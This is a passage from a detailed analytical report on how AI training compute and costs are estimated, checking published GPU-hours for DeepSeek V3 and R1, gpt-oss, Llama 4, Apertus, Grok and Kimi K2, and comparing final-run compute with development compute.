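Amodei argued that even the cost of the final run was unremarkable. He estimated that the cost of reaching a given capability falls about fourfold a year, and judged V3 to be about a factor of two behind the leading American models of a year earlier, so a cost one-eighth of theirs would be on trend. Eight times V3's $5.6 million is $45 million, which is within his "few $10M's" for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The argument depends on his unpublished cost for Sonnet and on his judgment of how far V3 lagged. He was also a competitor arguing for tighter export controls on chips. Still, unlike many commentators, he compared one final run with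 another.

### What a fleet of 50,000 GPUs can show

On January 31, SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek had access to around 50,000 Nvidia Hopper GPUs, which it shared with High-Flyer, the Chinese hedge fund it had emerged from. heise's *DeepSeek* breaks the estimate down into 10,000 H800s, 10,000 H100s and 30,000 H20s, a weaker chip that Nvidia made for China after export rules became stricter. Adding 10,000 older A100s brings the total to 60,000.

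SemiAnalysis put the cost of the servers at about $1.6 billion and the cost of operating them at $944 million. (Another site's summary of the article gives $1.3 billion for the servers, perhaps from an earlier version.) SemiAnalysis was "confident" that DeepSeek had invested more than $500 million in GPUs. The free part of the article doesn't explain how SemiAnalysis arrived at these numbers.

As the figure of 50,000 spread, people applied it to different chips. Alexandr Wang, then the head of the data company Scale AI, told CNBC that DeepSeek had 50,000 H100s, which heise suspects was a misunderstanding of the count of all Hopper chips. Amodei had made the same mistake in interviews and corrected it in his essay. Lambert attributed 50,000 "A100 equivalent" GPUs to Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis. An H100 has about three times the A100's peak rate, so these versions describe very different amounts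 of computing power. Amodei, heise, Tom's Hardware and TechSpot all relied on SemiAnalysis, so they don't independently confirm the figure.

Tom's Hardware set the fleet against the claim of "$6 million and 2,048 GPUs" as though one refuted the other. But a company can own 50,000 GPUs and use 2,048 of them for a particular run. In a year of 8,760 hours, 50,000 GPUs provide 438 million GPU-hours, and V3's declared training would have taken 0.6 percent of them. The share is larger if one leaves out the weaker chips, but it remains small:

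| GPUs counted | GPU-hours per year | V3's 2.788 million hours as a share |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 Hopper chips | 438 million | 0.6% |
| 20,000 H800s and H100s | 175 million | 1.6% |
| 10,000 H800s | 87.6 million | 3.2% |
| The 2,048 H800s that DeepSeek named | 17.9 million | 15.5% |

A large fleet shows that DeepSeek could have used more GPU-hours than it declared, but doesn't indicate that it did. A run of 10 million GPU-hours would have occupied 2,048 GPUs for 203 days, but 20,000 GPUs could have finished it in three weeks. The fleet is better evidence about development compute, because it had ample capacity for the experiments Lambert described.

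In May 2025, Zhao and colleagues at DeepSeek wrote that the cluster's network design could connect up to 16,384 GPUs, but that "policy and regulatory constraints" had limited the number they installed to just over 2,000. This supports the claim that V3 trained on 2,048 GPUs, although it comes from the same company. It doesn't contradict SemiAnalysis, because it describes one cluster and not everything DeepSeek owned. Lambert had already guessed that the 2,048 H800s were probably DeepSeek's best cluster for pretraining, and that its other GPUs were in different places or lacked fast enough connections.

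Whether DeepSeek had H100s matters mainly for export control, since the United States had banned their sale to China. American officials told Reuters in June 2025 that the company had obtained "large volumes" of them after the ban. Nvidia replied that DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired H800s. The answer makes little difference to a check of the GPU-hours, because both chips have the same peak rate and would imply the same utilization. The H100's faster links between chips would make the declared hours easier to achieve.

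The dollar figures in the dispute therefore measure different things:

| Amount | What it covers | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| $5.576 million | The final run of V3 | Declared hours at an assumed rent of $2 |
| $11 million to $22 million | Pretraining experiments for V3 | Lambert's guess of two to four times the run, at the same rent |
| $61 million | Buying 2,048 GPUs | $30,000 per chip |
| About $500 million a year | Running the whole company | Lambert's rough estimate, including staff |
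| $1.6 billion | Servers for the entire fleet | SemiAnalysis' estimate |

TechSpot reported the $1.6 billion as the true cost behind the model. That is as misleading as calling $5.576 million the cost of developing V3, because High-Flyer also used the same servers for its own work, and DeepSeek used them to answer users' questions and could use them again for later models.

### Whether other companies' models did part of the work

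SemiAnalysis also wrote that part of DeepSeek's training data "seems to be" from OpenAI's models. OpenAI forbids competitors from training on its models' outputs. If DeepSeek trained on them, it would have benefited from training that OpenAI had paid for.

This is hard to prove. Lambert pointed out that the web now contains so much ChatGPT text that any developer who collects web pages will pick some up, and that filtering it out is difficult. A model could therefore resemble ChatGPT without anyone having copied it deliberately. Amodei took no position and accepted DeepSeek's description of its training for the sake of argument. DeepSeek has since said that the web pages it collected contained many answers from OpenAI's models, but that it did not include them on purpose.

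Even if the accusation is true, the declared GPU-hours could be correct. Training on a token takes the same number of operations whether a person or another model wrote it. Generating the text takes little compute compared with pretraining. DeepSeek later reported using 5,000 GPU-hours to create R1's fine-tuning data, about 800,000 examples. Training the model that produces good answers takes far more. Using OpenAI's outputs would therefore not change the hours of V3's own run, but those hours would leave out some of the compute needed to build such a model without help from an existing one.

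### Matching the comparison with Llama

Training compute depends on active parameters, and Llama 3.1 405B has about eleven times as many as V3. Willison compared total parameters when he pointed out that Llama had taken eleven times as many GPU-hours as V3 although it was the smaller model, with 405 billion parameters against V3's 685 billion. The 685 billion include the extra module for predicting a further token.

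Meta's chips did about as much model arithmetic per declared hour as DeepSeek's, although Lambert said V3's numbers "made Meta look wasteful with GPUs". DeepSeek's advantage was getting a model of similar or better quality from far fewer operations. One can't establish that from GPU-hours, because it depends on how one measures quality. Willison considered V3 comparable to Claude 3.5 Sonnet on benchmarks, while Amodei said Sonnet was still notably better in many tests.

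The hours must also cover the same kind of work. Both companies' figures leave out most or all of the earlier research. Adding Lambert's estimate of V3's experiments to DeepSeek's total, but leaving Meta's unchanged, would lower the ratio of Meta's hours to DeepSeek's from 11 to between 2.2 and 3.7. Using the 39.3 million hours for all three Llama 3.1 models, with DeepSeek's original total, would raise it to 14. Neither change would reflect a difference in the efficiency of the two final runs.

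### R1: an estimate and the later disclosure

DeepSeek made R1 mainly through reinforcement learning, scoring several of the model's answers to each question. It first applied this method directly to V3's base model, producing R1-Zero. It then returned to the base model, fine-tuned it on examples, some of them from R1-Zero, and did more reinforcement learning.

SemiAnalysis considered it "not an accident" that the January paper omitted the compute used, because the number would have revealed that DeepSeek had more GPUs than its public account suggested. Amodei, by contrast, thought that producing R1 from V3 was "probably very cheap". Epoch AI estimated the cost of R1-Zero by multiplying the number of training steps by the questions per step, the answers per question, the average answer length and the active parameters. It then allowed 8 FLOP per parameter per token, four for generating the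 answer and four for the backward pass. Generation usually takes two, but V3's attention method requires unusually many operations when the model generates text. The result was 6.1 × 10^23 FLOP, or about $1 million.

The peer-reviewed version of *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), by Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues, appeared in *Nature* in September 2025. Its supplement gives the hours. R1-Zero took about 198 hours on 512 H800s, or 101,000 GPU-hours. The later training of R1 took about 80 hours on the same number of chips, or 41,000 GPU-hours, and creating the fine-tuning data took 5,000. The total is 147,000 GPU-hours, which DeepSeek again priced at $2 each, for $294,000. (The supplement also describes the 80 hours as "about 4 days", which would be 96 hours and add some 8,000 GPU-hours.)

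The paper also gives most of the numbers that Epoch AI had to guess:

| R1-Zero | Epoch AI's estimate, January 2025 | DeepSeek's disclosure, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Training steps | 8,000 | 10,400 |
| Questions per step | 1,024 | 32 |
| Answers per question | 64 | 16 |
| Answers in total | 524 million | 5.3 million |
| FLOP, at 4,000 tokens per answer | 6.1 × 10^23 | About 6.3 × 10^21 (calculated) |
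| GPU-hours | About 490,000 (implied) | 101,000 |
| Cost at $2 per hour | About $1 million | $202,000 |

Epoch AI's cost estimate was five times too high, but its estimate of the number of answers was almost a hundred times too high. It had taken the batch size of 1,024 and the 64 answers per question from DeepSeek's earlier work, and warned that these were its biggest source of uncertainty. Misreading the batch size may explain most of the error in the number of answers. In *DeepSeek-R1*, a "batch size of 512" means 512 answers, 16 to each of 32 questions. If DeepSeek counted the same way in its earlier work, the 1,024 already included the 64 answers per question, and Epoch AI multiplied by 64 a second time.

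A second error offset most of the first. Epoch AI assumed that each chip would run at about the same speed as in pretraining, roughly 345 trillion FLOP/s. If answers averaged 4,000 tokens, the disclosed hours imply about 17 trillion FLOP/s per chip, less than 2 percent of the BF16 peak. At 8,000 tokens, utilization would still be under 4 percent, and Epoch AI had considered even 5 percent unrealistically low.

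There are good reasons for such a low rate here, though it would be suspicious in pretraining. A model writes its answers one token at a time, and Zhao and colleagues explain that chips doing this work spend most of their time fetching data from memory. The longest answers also delay the rest. DeepSeek generated answers in rounds of 8,192, enough for 16 training steps, so R1-Zero needed 650 rounds, with an average of 18 minutes for each. The maximum answer length was 32,768 tokens for the first 8,200 steps and 65,536 after that. At 50 tokens per second, the speed at which DeepSeek served R1 to users, an answer of maximum length would take 11 minutes in the earlier rounds and 22 in the later ones. If every round contained at least one such answer and DeepSeek waited for it, generation alone would take 143 of the 198 hours. The actual speed during training is unknown, and DeepSeek may have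 overlapped some of the work, but the declared time is plausible.

If the disclosure is accurate, SemiAnalysis was wrong about why DeepSeek had omitted the compute. The main training of R1 needed only a quarter as many GPUs as V3's. But like V3's figure, the $294,000 is not a development budget. DeepSeek acknowledged using A100s for preparatory experiments with a 30-billion-parameter model but gave no hours for them.

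The larger omission was V3, the model R1 started from, which had already cost DeepSeek more than $5 million to train. CTV News' *China's DeepSeek says its hit AI model cost just US$294,000 to train*, a Reuters article, didn't mention this, but reported the $294,000 alongside a 2023 statement by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that training foundation models had cost "much more" than $100 million. The only training time it gave was 80 hours on 512 chips, which at $2 per GPU-hour comes to $82,000, less than a third of the total. ITPro's *DeepSeek's R1 model training costs pour cold water* put the training costs at $294,000 "all told" and said they refuted Amodei's prediction that a new model could one day cost $100 billion.

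Other outlets reported the two models' costs separately. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* reported that the $294,000 for R1 came on top of roughly $6 million for its base model, V3. The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000* made the same distinction and added that outside estimates for V3 ranged from tens of millions to several hundred million dollars. Such a wide range suggests that the estimates covered different costs.

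The two declared totals add up to about 2.9 million GPU-hours, or $5.9 million, for training R1 from the beginning. V3 accounts for 95 percent of that. Altman's $100 million is at least 340 times the cost reported for R1, but only 17 times the combined figure. He didn't specify what his number included. Neither of DeepSeek's totals includes the early R1-series model that helped to train V3.

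## 2025: partial disclosures and the estimates built on them

Readers can check DeepSeek-V3's GPU-hours because DeepSeek also published the model's active parameters and number of training tokens. Several developers that released figures in 2025 left out one of these inputs or didn't make clear which work their GPU-hours covered. When an input is missing, the same arithmetic can estimate it but can no longer check the published figures.

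### gpt-oss-120b: GPU-hours without a token count

In August 2025, OpenAI released two mixture-of-experts models whose weights anyone can download. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the training run for the larger one took 2.1 million H100-hours. The model has 116.8 billion parameters, 5.13 billion of them active. OpenAI describes the training data only as "trillions of tokens".

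At the BF16 peak, H100s could execute 7.5 × 10^24 FLOP in 2.1 million hours. Multiplying that by an assumed utilization and dividing by 6 × 5.13 billion gives the number of tokens:

| Training tokens | Utilization needed to match 2.1 million hours |
|---|---|
| 15 trillion (about as many as DeepSeek-V3) | 6% |
| 40 trillion (as many as Llama 4 Scout) | 16% |
| 73 trillion | 30% |
| 97 trillion | 40% |

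At ordinary utilization, OpenAI would have trained a fairly small model on about twice as many tokens as Meta used for Llama 4 Scout. This is possible because the 6ND rule counts repeated tokens each time. Four passes over 20 trillion tokens would count as 80 trillion. OpenAI doesn't state which number format it used in pretraining. FP8 would double the peak throughput, so the same utilization percentages would imply 146 to 194 trillion tokens, which is harder to believe.

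Training on long sequences can't explain much of this. Half of the model's 36 layers compare each token only with those in a 128-token window, and the other half compare it with all earlier tokens. At the maximum length of 131,072 tokens, causal attention adds about 58 billion FLOP per token to the 31 billion given by the 6ND rule. If OpenAI had trained only on sequences of that length, the GPU-hours would be enough for 25 to 34 trillion tokens. But Meta used long sequences for about 5 percent of Llama 3.1's tokens, and DeepSeek for less than 1 percent of V3's. If OpenAI used them for 5 percent, the token estimate would fall by less than a tenth.

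Low utilization is a more plausible explanation. The model is 2,880 units wide, compared with 7,168 for DeepSeek-V3, and chips work less efficiently on smaller matrices. Each token must also be sent to four experts in every layer. However, this traffic per active parameter is at most 1.8 times that of DeepSeek-V3, which reached 35 percent utilization calculated the same way, so the traffic alone probably wouldn't lower utilization to 6 percent.

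The 2.1 million hours might also include reinforcement learning. OpenAI reports them under "Pretraining" and describes the later training separately, which suggests that they don't, but it also says the training run required them "to complete", which could refer to all of the training. If pretraining covered 30 trillion tokens at 35 percent utilization, it would have taken 0.74 million hours and left 1.36 million for reinforcement learning, nine times what DeepSeek declared for R1. OpenAI says it used techniques similar to those for its reasoning model o3, so a large reinforcement learning effort is conceivable.

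The smaller model, gpt-oss-20b, complicates all these explanations. It took "almost 10x fewer" hours, or a little over 210,000, although it has 70 percent as many active parameters. At 30 to 40 percent utilization, its hours imply 10 to 14 trillion training tokens, which is an ordinary number. Long texts, reinforcement learning and the difficulties of sparse models should have affected both models, so they don't readily explain why the larger one took about seven times as many hours per active parameter. OpenAI may have trained the smaller model on far fewer tokens, perhaps with the larger one as its teacher, or the larger run may have been unusually inefficient. The larger model's published hours support an estimate of 2.2 to 3.0 × 10^24 FLOP if they cover ordinary BF16 pretraining, but they aren't enough to determine its token count.

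### Llama 4: two students and an uncounted teacher

Meta published both training token counts and GPU-hours for the two Llama 4 models it released in April 2025. Microsoft reproduces Meta's model card in *Llama 4 Scout 17B 16E Instruct*, a page for its cloud customers. The *Meta Transparency Report* from Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models lists the same token counts, but it cites Meta's card, so it doesn't independently confirm them.

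| Model | Active parameters | Tokens | Training FLOP (6ND) | H100-hours | Hours per trillion tokens | Implied utilization (BF16) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout | 17 billion | About 40 trillion | 4.1 × 10^24 | 5.0 million | 125,000 | 23% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 17 billion | About 22 trillion | 2.2 × 10^24 | 2.38 million | 108,000 | 26% |

Both percentages are below the 34.5 percent for Llama 3.1 405B, but they are not low enough to suggest an error. A mixture-of-experts model spends more time moving data between chips, and the 6ND rule again leaves out attention. Meta also stated the scope more clearly this time, attributing the combined 7.38 million hours to "model pre-training", so fine-tuning should not account for the lower utilization.

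Scout took 16 percent more hours per token than Maverick, even though the two have the same number of active parameters. Maverick might be expected to take more, because it has 128 experts to Scout's 16 and 400 billion total parameters to Scout's 109 billion. Longer training sequences could explain the difference, since Scout accepts up to 10 million tokens at once and Maverick 1 million. The model card doesn't give their lengths, so readers can't calculate how much computation attention added.

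In its announcement, Meta said that a much larger model, Llama 4 Behemoth, was a teacher for the new models and was still in training. The card lists no hours for Behemoth. Epoch AI estimates its training at 5.2 × 10^25 FLOP, 23 times Maverick's total. At Maverick's utilization, that would take about 55 million H100-hours. Maverick's 2.38 million hours may be correct for its own pretraining, but they don't include Behemoth's training.

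### Apertus 70B: hours with a stated omission

Apertus is an open multilingual model that Swiss public institutions trained on Alps, a national supercomputer. Its developers published FLOP, tokens and GPU-hours, and said what the GPU-hours left out. *Apertus* (2025) estimates that training the 70-billion-parameter version on 15 trillion tokens took 6.74 × 10^24 FLOP. That is 7 percent more than the 6.3 × 10^24 given by the 6ND rule. Attention added about the same percentage for Llama 2 70B, so the published total probably includes attention.

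The main run used around 6 million GPU-hours on Nvidia's GH200, a module that combines a Hopper GPU with a CPU. The implied utilization is 32 percent of the H100's BF16 peak, or 29 percent if one counts only the 6ND FLOP. The team warns that 6 million is an underestimate because it excludes time lost to loading weights, early performance problems, failures and downtime.

The team also estimates that a well-prepared system could realistically train the model in about 90 days on 4,096 GPUs, including overheads. That is 8.8 million GPU-hours, nearly 50 percent more than the 6 million, and it lowers the implied utilization to 21 percent. Neither figure counts all the time the GPUs were allocated, since even the higher one assumes that the early problems are already solved. The team's energy estimate of 5 GWh uses the higher figure, since 8.8 million GPU-hours at 560 watts comes to 4.95 GWh, while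 6 million would give 3.4 GWh.

Fixing those early problems took considerable work. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (2026), by engineers from the supercomputing center, two Swiss universities, Nvidia and the computer maker HPE, describes how they had to remove storage bottlenecks and stabilize the network between the chips before the supercomputer, which was built for scientific research, could keep one training job running for weeks.

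Llama 3.1 70B is a convenient comparison because its 70 billion parameters and about 15 trillion tokens give the same 6ND total as Apertus. Meta declared 7.0 million H100-hours for it, between the two Apertus figures. The Swiss public team would therefore seem more efficient than Meta if judged by its 6 million figure, but less efficient if judged by its 8.8 million figure. Neither conclusion is safe, because Meta doesn't say how much downtime its own figure includes.

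### Grok 3: a cluster, a duration and 200 million hours

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, introduced Grok 3 in February 2025. Epoch AI estimates its training at 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP, twelve times the total for Llama 3.1 405B. It bases the estimate on the training time, the available hardware, and statements by xAI and Musk.

One can test such an estimate by asking how long the cluster would have needed. Buntz (2025), in *Musk's xAI launches Grok 3*, reports that xAI first installed 100,000 GPUs and then doubled the number. The table assumes H100s at their BF16 peak:

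| Utilization | GPU-hours for 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP | Days on 100,000 GPUs | Days on 200,000 GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 430 million | 179 | 90 |
| 40% | 323 million | 135 | 67 |
| 50% | 258 million | 108 | 54 |
| 65% | 200 million | 83 | 42 |

The last row matters because articles about the launch gave 200 million GPU-hours. Combined with Epoch AI's FLOP estimate, that figure would mean an average utilization of 65 percent, nearly twice what Meta and DeepSeek achieved on far fewer chips. Either the reported GPU-hours are too low, the FLOP estimate is too high, or xAI did much of the training in FP8.

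It is also doubtful that xAI published the figure of 200 million GPU-hours. Smartprix's *xAI Announces Grok 3 AI Model Trained With 200 Million GPU-Hours* attributes it to the company but quotes no statement. Buntz writes that Grok 3 "reportedly" used that many hours and cites Wikipedia below a list comparing Grok 3 with other models. In *Grok 3 Scales Up*, the education company DeepLearning.AI says that xAI has not disclosed how much processing it used. Without a traceable statement from xAI, the figure can't be treated as a declared total.

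The choice between two multiples of Grok 2's compute could account for the whole discrepancy. Before the launch, Tom's Hardware reported Musk's statement that pretraining had taken ten times the compute of Grok 2. Epoch AI puts Grok 2 at 3.0 × 10^25 FLOP, so Grok 3 would be at 3.0 × 10^26, and 200 million hours would imply an ordinary 42 percent utilization. According to Buntz, Musk also said that the new supercomputer might be closer to fifteen times as powerful as xAI's previous one. Fifteen times the Grok 2 estimate is 4.5 × 10^26, almost exactly Epoch AI's figure for Grok 3, though a computer's power doesn't show how much compute a particular run used.

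Epoch AI estimated that the next model, Grok 4, took 246 million H100-hours, based on Grok 3's training resources and assumptions about how much xAI had scaled them up. It calls xAI's public statements "often vague". From the hours, it derived 310 GWh of electricity, 750 million liters of water, 150,000 tons of CO2 and a cost of $490 million, or roughly $2 in rent per H100-hour. Any error in the hours would change all four figures in proportion. Epoch AI's estimate of about 5 × 10^26 FLOP for Grok 4 implies 57 percent utilization over those hours, again above the 30 to 50 percent it considers typical.

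### Kimi K2 Thinking: a price from an unnamed source

In November 2025, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K2 Thinking, a reasoning model. CNBC reported a cost of $4.6 million, citing one unnamed source familiar with the matter. Willison quoted CNBC's sentence, and The Decoder's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking sets new agentic reasoning records* added the figure as an update. Both attributed it to CNBC, so the reports amount to one piece of evidence.

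Moonshot's chief executive, Yang Zhilin, answered questions on Reddit a few days later about the reported USD4.6 million training cost. Lv (2025), in *Moonshot AI's CEO Says Reported USD4.6 Million Cost of Training Kimi K2*, quotes him as saying that it "is not an official number" and that training costs are hard to quantify because a major part is research and experiments. zhangxinyue (2025), writing for the news site TMTPost, words his answer differently and includes a mention of failed experiments. Yang did not confirm the amount or give another one.

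The $4.6 million price is at least plausible for a final run. iTiger's *Yang Zhilin Responds*, a repost of commentary on the Reddit session, says that Moonshot trained K2 on H800s with 15.5 trillion tokens. At DeepSeek's rental rate of $2 per GPU-hour, the price would buy 2.3 million GPU-hours, or 148,000 per trillion tokens. DeepSeek needed 180,000 per trillion for V3, which has somewhat more active parameters. But this comparison assumes both the rental rate and what the price covers. CNBC attached the price to K2 Thinking, while The Decoder attached it to K2, the model Moonshot built K2 Thinking on. If the price covered only the additional reasoning training, the 2.3 million GPU-hours would be 16 times R1's total. Moonshot published no GPU-hours that would show which account is right.

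### How Epoch AI chooses a method and grades the result

Epoch AI's database covers 3,731 models, but only 1,429 (38 percent) have a value for training compute. Epoch counts operations where it can, but some entries also use hardware time. In its notes on Llama 2 70B, Epoch multiplies Meta's GPU-hours by the A100's peak throughput and an assumed utilization of 40 percent, which gives 7.7 × 10^23 FLOP. The 6ND rule gives 8.4 × 10^23. The database's value is between the two, at 8.1 × 10^23.

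That entry also lists an MFU of 41.9 percent, which equals 8.1 × 10^23 divided by the peak FLOP in Meta's declared hours. Because that compromise value rests partly on the assumed 40 percent, the listed MFU does too, and is not an independent measurement. Anyone using the database to find typical utilization rates would therefore need to read the notes on each entry.

When a developer publishes neither kind of input, Epoch AI may estimate compute from benchmark scores. For each benchmark, it fits an S-shaped curve to the scores of models with known training compute, then reads off the compute that corresponds to the new model's score. The estimate is the median across all available benchmarks. Epoch AI doesn't use this method for reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, because the extra compute they use when answering questions may raise their scores.

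Epoch AI has three main confidence grades, each defined as a 90 percent interval:

| Grade | Range either way | Typical case |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | A factor of 3 | The developer reports the figures, or only utilization is missing |
| Likely | A factor of 10 | The number format or chip settings are also unclear |
| Speculative | A factor of 31 | Hardware and duration come from credible guesses or secondhand reports, as for GPT-4 |

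A single confidence grade covers training compute, parameters and dataset size, and reflects whichever is most uncertain. Missing utilization alone doesn't lower the grade, but the compute estimate can also depend heavily on what work the GPU-hours cover, as it does for gpt-oss-120b. At 40 percent utilization, the model's reported GPU-hours give 3.0 × 10^24 FLOP, and allowing for a factor of three either way puts the lower bound at 1.0 × 10^24. If OpenAI pretrained the model on 15 trillion tokens and spent the remaining hours on something else, pretraining took only 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP, less than half that lower bound.

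A wrong number format can also double or halve a hardware-based estimate. Epoch AI uses a language model to help fill in the number-format field. In a test on 192 models, the error rate was 4 percent.

In its list of models above 10^25 FLOP, Epoch AI labels its Grok 3 estimate "High-precision". Llama 3.1 405B, which is much better documented, has the same label. So does Behemoth, although Epoch AI calls that estimate preliminary because Meta was still training the model. If the label means accurate to within a factor of three, Grok 3's range runs from 1.5 × 10^26 to 1.4 × 10^27 FLOP, which includes the 3.0 × 10^26 implied by Musk's tenfold comparison. So the label may be accurate, but it suggests much more precision for Grok 3 than the public evidence supports.

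Epoch AI revises its definitions as well as its entries. According to its *Changelog*, the confidence grades became 90 percent intervals in June 2024, and in May 2025 Epoch AI changed its formula for power draw and clarified several fields. Its *Overview* says that the documentation covers how staff add entries and audit their accuracy. Epoch AI also keeps notes on individual estimates and asks readers to report mistakes. Anyone citing its figures should therefore include the date, particularly for a model still in training.

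### How the estimates have compared with known values

Epoch AI tested its benchmark method by leaving out models whose training compute it already knew and estimating their compute from the rest. The average error was a factor of 2.2, with a 90 percent interval from 1.1 to 5.0. The estimate for Qwen-2 was only 13 percent too high, and the one for Llama 3.1 405B was about a third too low. But the estimate for DeepSeek-V2 was 4.6 × 10^24 FLOP, when the actual figure was 1.0 × 10^24. The method gives higher compute estimates for higher scores, so it overestimates the compute of a model that reached its score through a more efficient design. Epoch AI declined to use the method for Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro because algorithms had improved since the release of the models used to fit the curves.

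Epoch AI knew the correct answers when it designed the method, so this test differs from comparing a published estimate with a later disclosure. DeepSeek's disclosures allowed two such comparisons in 2025. They showed that Epoch AI had assumed the wrong version of the H800 for V3, and that its estimate of R1-Zero's operations was almost a hundred times too high. An error of that size would exceed even the "Speculative" interval, though Epoch AI published the R1 estimate in an essay, not as a graded database entry. Two cases from one company are too few to establish an error rate.

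For many closed models, there are no published figures to compare. Epoch AI estimated that training Claude 3.7 Sonnet took between 1.1 × 10^25 and 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP, a ninefold range, based on Anthropic's comment that the model cost "a few tens of millions of dollars" to train. It gives no specific estimates for GPT-4.1, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, only that training each probably took more than 10^25 FLOP.

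The list includes no models released in 2026. In a September 2026 research summary, Epoch AI still named Grok 4, from 2025, as the largest known training run. That month it also introduced estimates of how much computing capacity five leading developers use for research, training and serving users (*Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, 2026). These estimates can set an upper limit on the computing capacity a company could have used for a model, but they can't show how much went into any particular run.

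## How much compute the final run leaves out

A few developers have published how much compute they used to develop a model, apart from its final training run. This development compute ranges from about 0.5 to more than 4.5 times the compute of the final run. The ratios below divide development compute by final-run compute.

### GPU-hours for single projects

SmolLM3 is a model with 3 billion parameters, which the company Hugging Face trained on 11 trillion tokens. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) breaks down the GPU time:

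| Phase | GPUs | Days | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main pretraining run | 384 | 30 | 276,480 |
| Ablations for pretraining | 192 | 15 | 69,120 |
| Ablations for mid-training | 192 | 10 | 46,080 |
| Restart and debugging | 384 / 192 | 3 / 4 | 46,080 |

Mid-training is a late stage of pretraining that uses more carefully chosen data. The last three rows add up to 161,280 GPU-hours, a ratio of 0.58. Each figure is the number of GPUs multiplied by whole days, so it measures allocated time, and the main run's figure includes occasional downtime. The accompanying text gives 20 days for the pretraining ablations instead of the table's 15, which would raise the ratio to 0.67.

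The GPU-hours reported for ablations are plausible. Hugging Face ran more than 100 ablations, in two sizes. Training a 1-billion-parameter model on 45 billion tokens took about 300 GPU-hours at the published speed. Training the full 3-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens would have taken about 2,500 GPU-hours at the main run's average speed. About 60 small ablations and 40 large ones would account for the 115,200 GPU-hours in the table.

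SmolLM3's ratio is low partly because the account covers only pretraining and mid-training. It leaves out experiments with fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, as well as the work on SmolLM2, the earlier model whose recipe the team started from.

The Allen Institute for AI has published two accounts of its OLMo models. One of them, *Holistically Evaluating the Environmental Impact of Creating Language Models* (Morrison, Na and colleagues, 2025), covers models with up to 13 billion active parameters. The 813 development runs, which include failed runs, searches for good training settings and tests of design changes, took 680,000 of the 1.65 million total GPU-hours. The final runs took the other 970,000, so the ratio of development to final-run GPU-hours was 0.70.

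The ratio is lower when measured in energy. Development used 459 MWh and final training used 913 MWh, a ratio of 0.50. The energy and GPU-hour figures probably don't cover the same runs. If all 913 MWh had been used during the 970,000 GPU-hours, each GPU would have drawn about 780 watts after subtracting data center overhead, but an H100 draws at most 700. The GPU-hours seem to leave out one model, which was trained on a different computer, LUMI. Without that model's 149 MWh, the energy ratio is 0.60.

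The "final" runs also include six models that the institute trained for internal experiments and never released. Moving their 84 MWh to development raises the original energy ratio from 0.50 to 0.66.

The 2026 account covers Olmo 3, a family with 7 and 32 billion parameters. Each size comes in an "Instruct" version, which answers directly, and a "Think" version, which reasons at length first. Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, report 6.85 million GPU-hours of development and 1.49 million for the final runs, a ratio of 4.6. They also break the hours down by stage:

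| Stage | Development GPU-hours | Final-run GPU-hours | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 2,789,689 | 1,284,762 | 2.2 |
| Mid-training, data mixing and long texts | 2,418,870 | 62,183 | 39 |
| Fine-tuning on example answers | 278,342 | 21,293 | 13 |
| Training on better and worse answers | 65,322 | 1,947 | 34 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1,297,488 | 115,142 | 11 |
| Total | 6,849,711 | 1,485,329 | 4.6 |

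These figures exclude another 4.87 million hours spent generating training data on AMD chips in the Frontier supercomputer. Those hours are equivalent to about 0.94 million H100-hours when converted by peak rate, and counting them as development raises the ratio to 5.2.

Development's share of compute grew more between the two papers than the 2026 paper suggests. That paper compares 82 percent of all compute for Olmo 3 with "approximately 50%" for the earlier models. But the 2025 paper put development at about 50 percent of *training*, not of the total. Development made up 41 percent of the total in GPU-hours and 33 percent in energy.

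Morrison and colleagues attribute the growth to the added stages, each of which needs its own experiments, but that explains only part of it, because Olmo 3's pretraining alone has a ratio of 2.2, three times that of the entire earlier project. The earlier project also divided its development among more final runs. A high ratio isn't new, since LLaMA's development total is 2.4 to 3.2 times its final runs by the same measure.

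Even within one organization, a model's GPU-hours depend on the counting method. The technical report *Olmo 3* (2025) uses elapsed time to estimate that the 32-billion-parameter model cost $2.75 million at $2 per H100-hour, which implies 1.375 million GPU-hours. The later study lists 1.22 million for the final runs of both 32-billion-parameter versions. The elapsed time includes about nine days of post-training, during which the team ran each stage several times with different settings. The later study counts such trials as development, which probably explains part of the difference.

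### Company spending over a year

For whole companies, the available figures are in dollars. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024. Press reports based on documents OpenAI had shown investors gave $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research, with the research cost spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed two years and doubled the research figure. With three years, the total would be $6 billion.

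Epoch AI had to estimate the cost of the final runs. Most of that cost comes from GPT-4.5, which Epoch assumed was trained on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per GPU-hour. The middle of those ranges gives about 185 million GPU-hours and $390 million, out of roughly $480 million for all final runs. Epoch based its estimate of the cluster size partly on satellite images of a Microsoft data center in Arizona.

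Two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai (also known as Zhipu), disclosed their research and development compute when they listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared that spending with the estimated cost of the models each company released about a quarter later:

| Company | Spending period | R&D compute | Share for final runs | Other spending ÷ final runs |
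|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | 9.4 |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | 3.4 |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | 7.1 |

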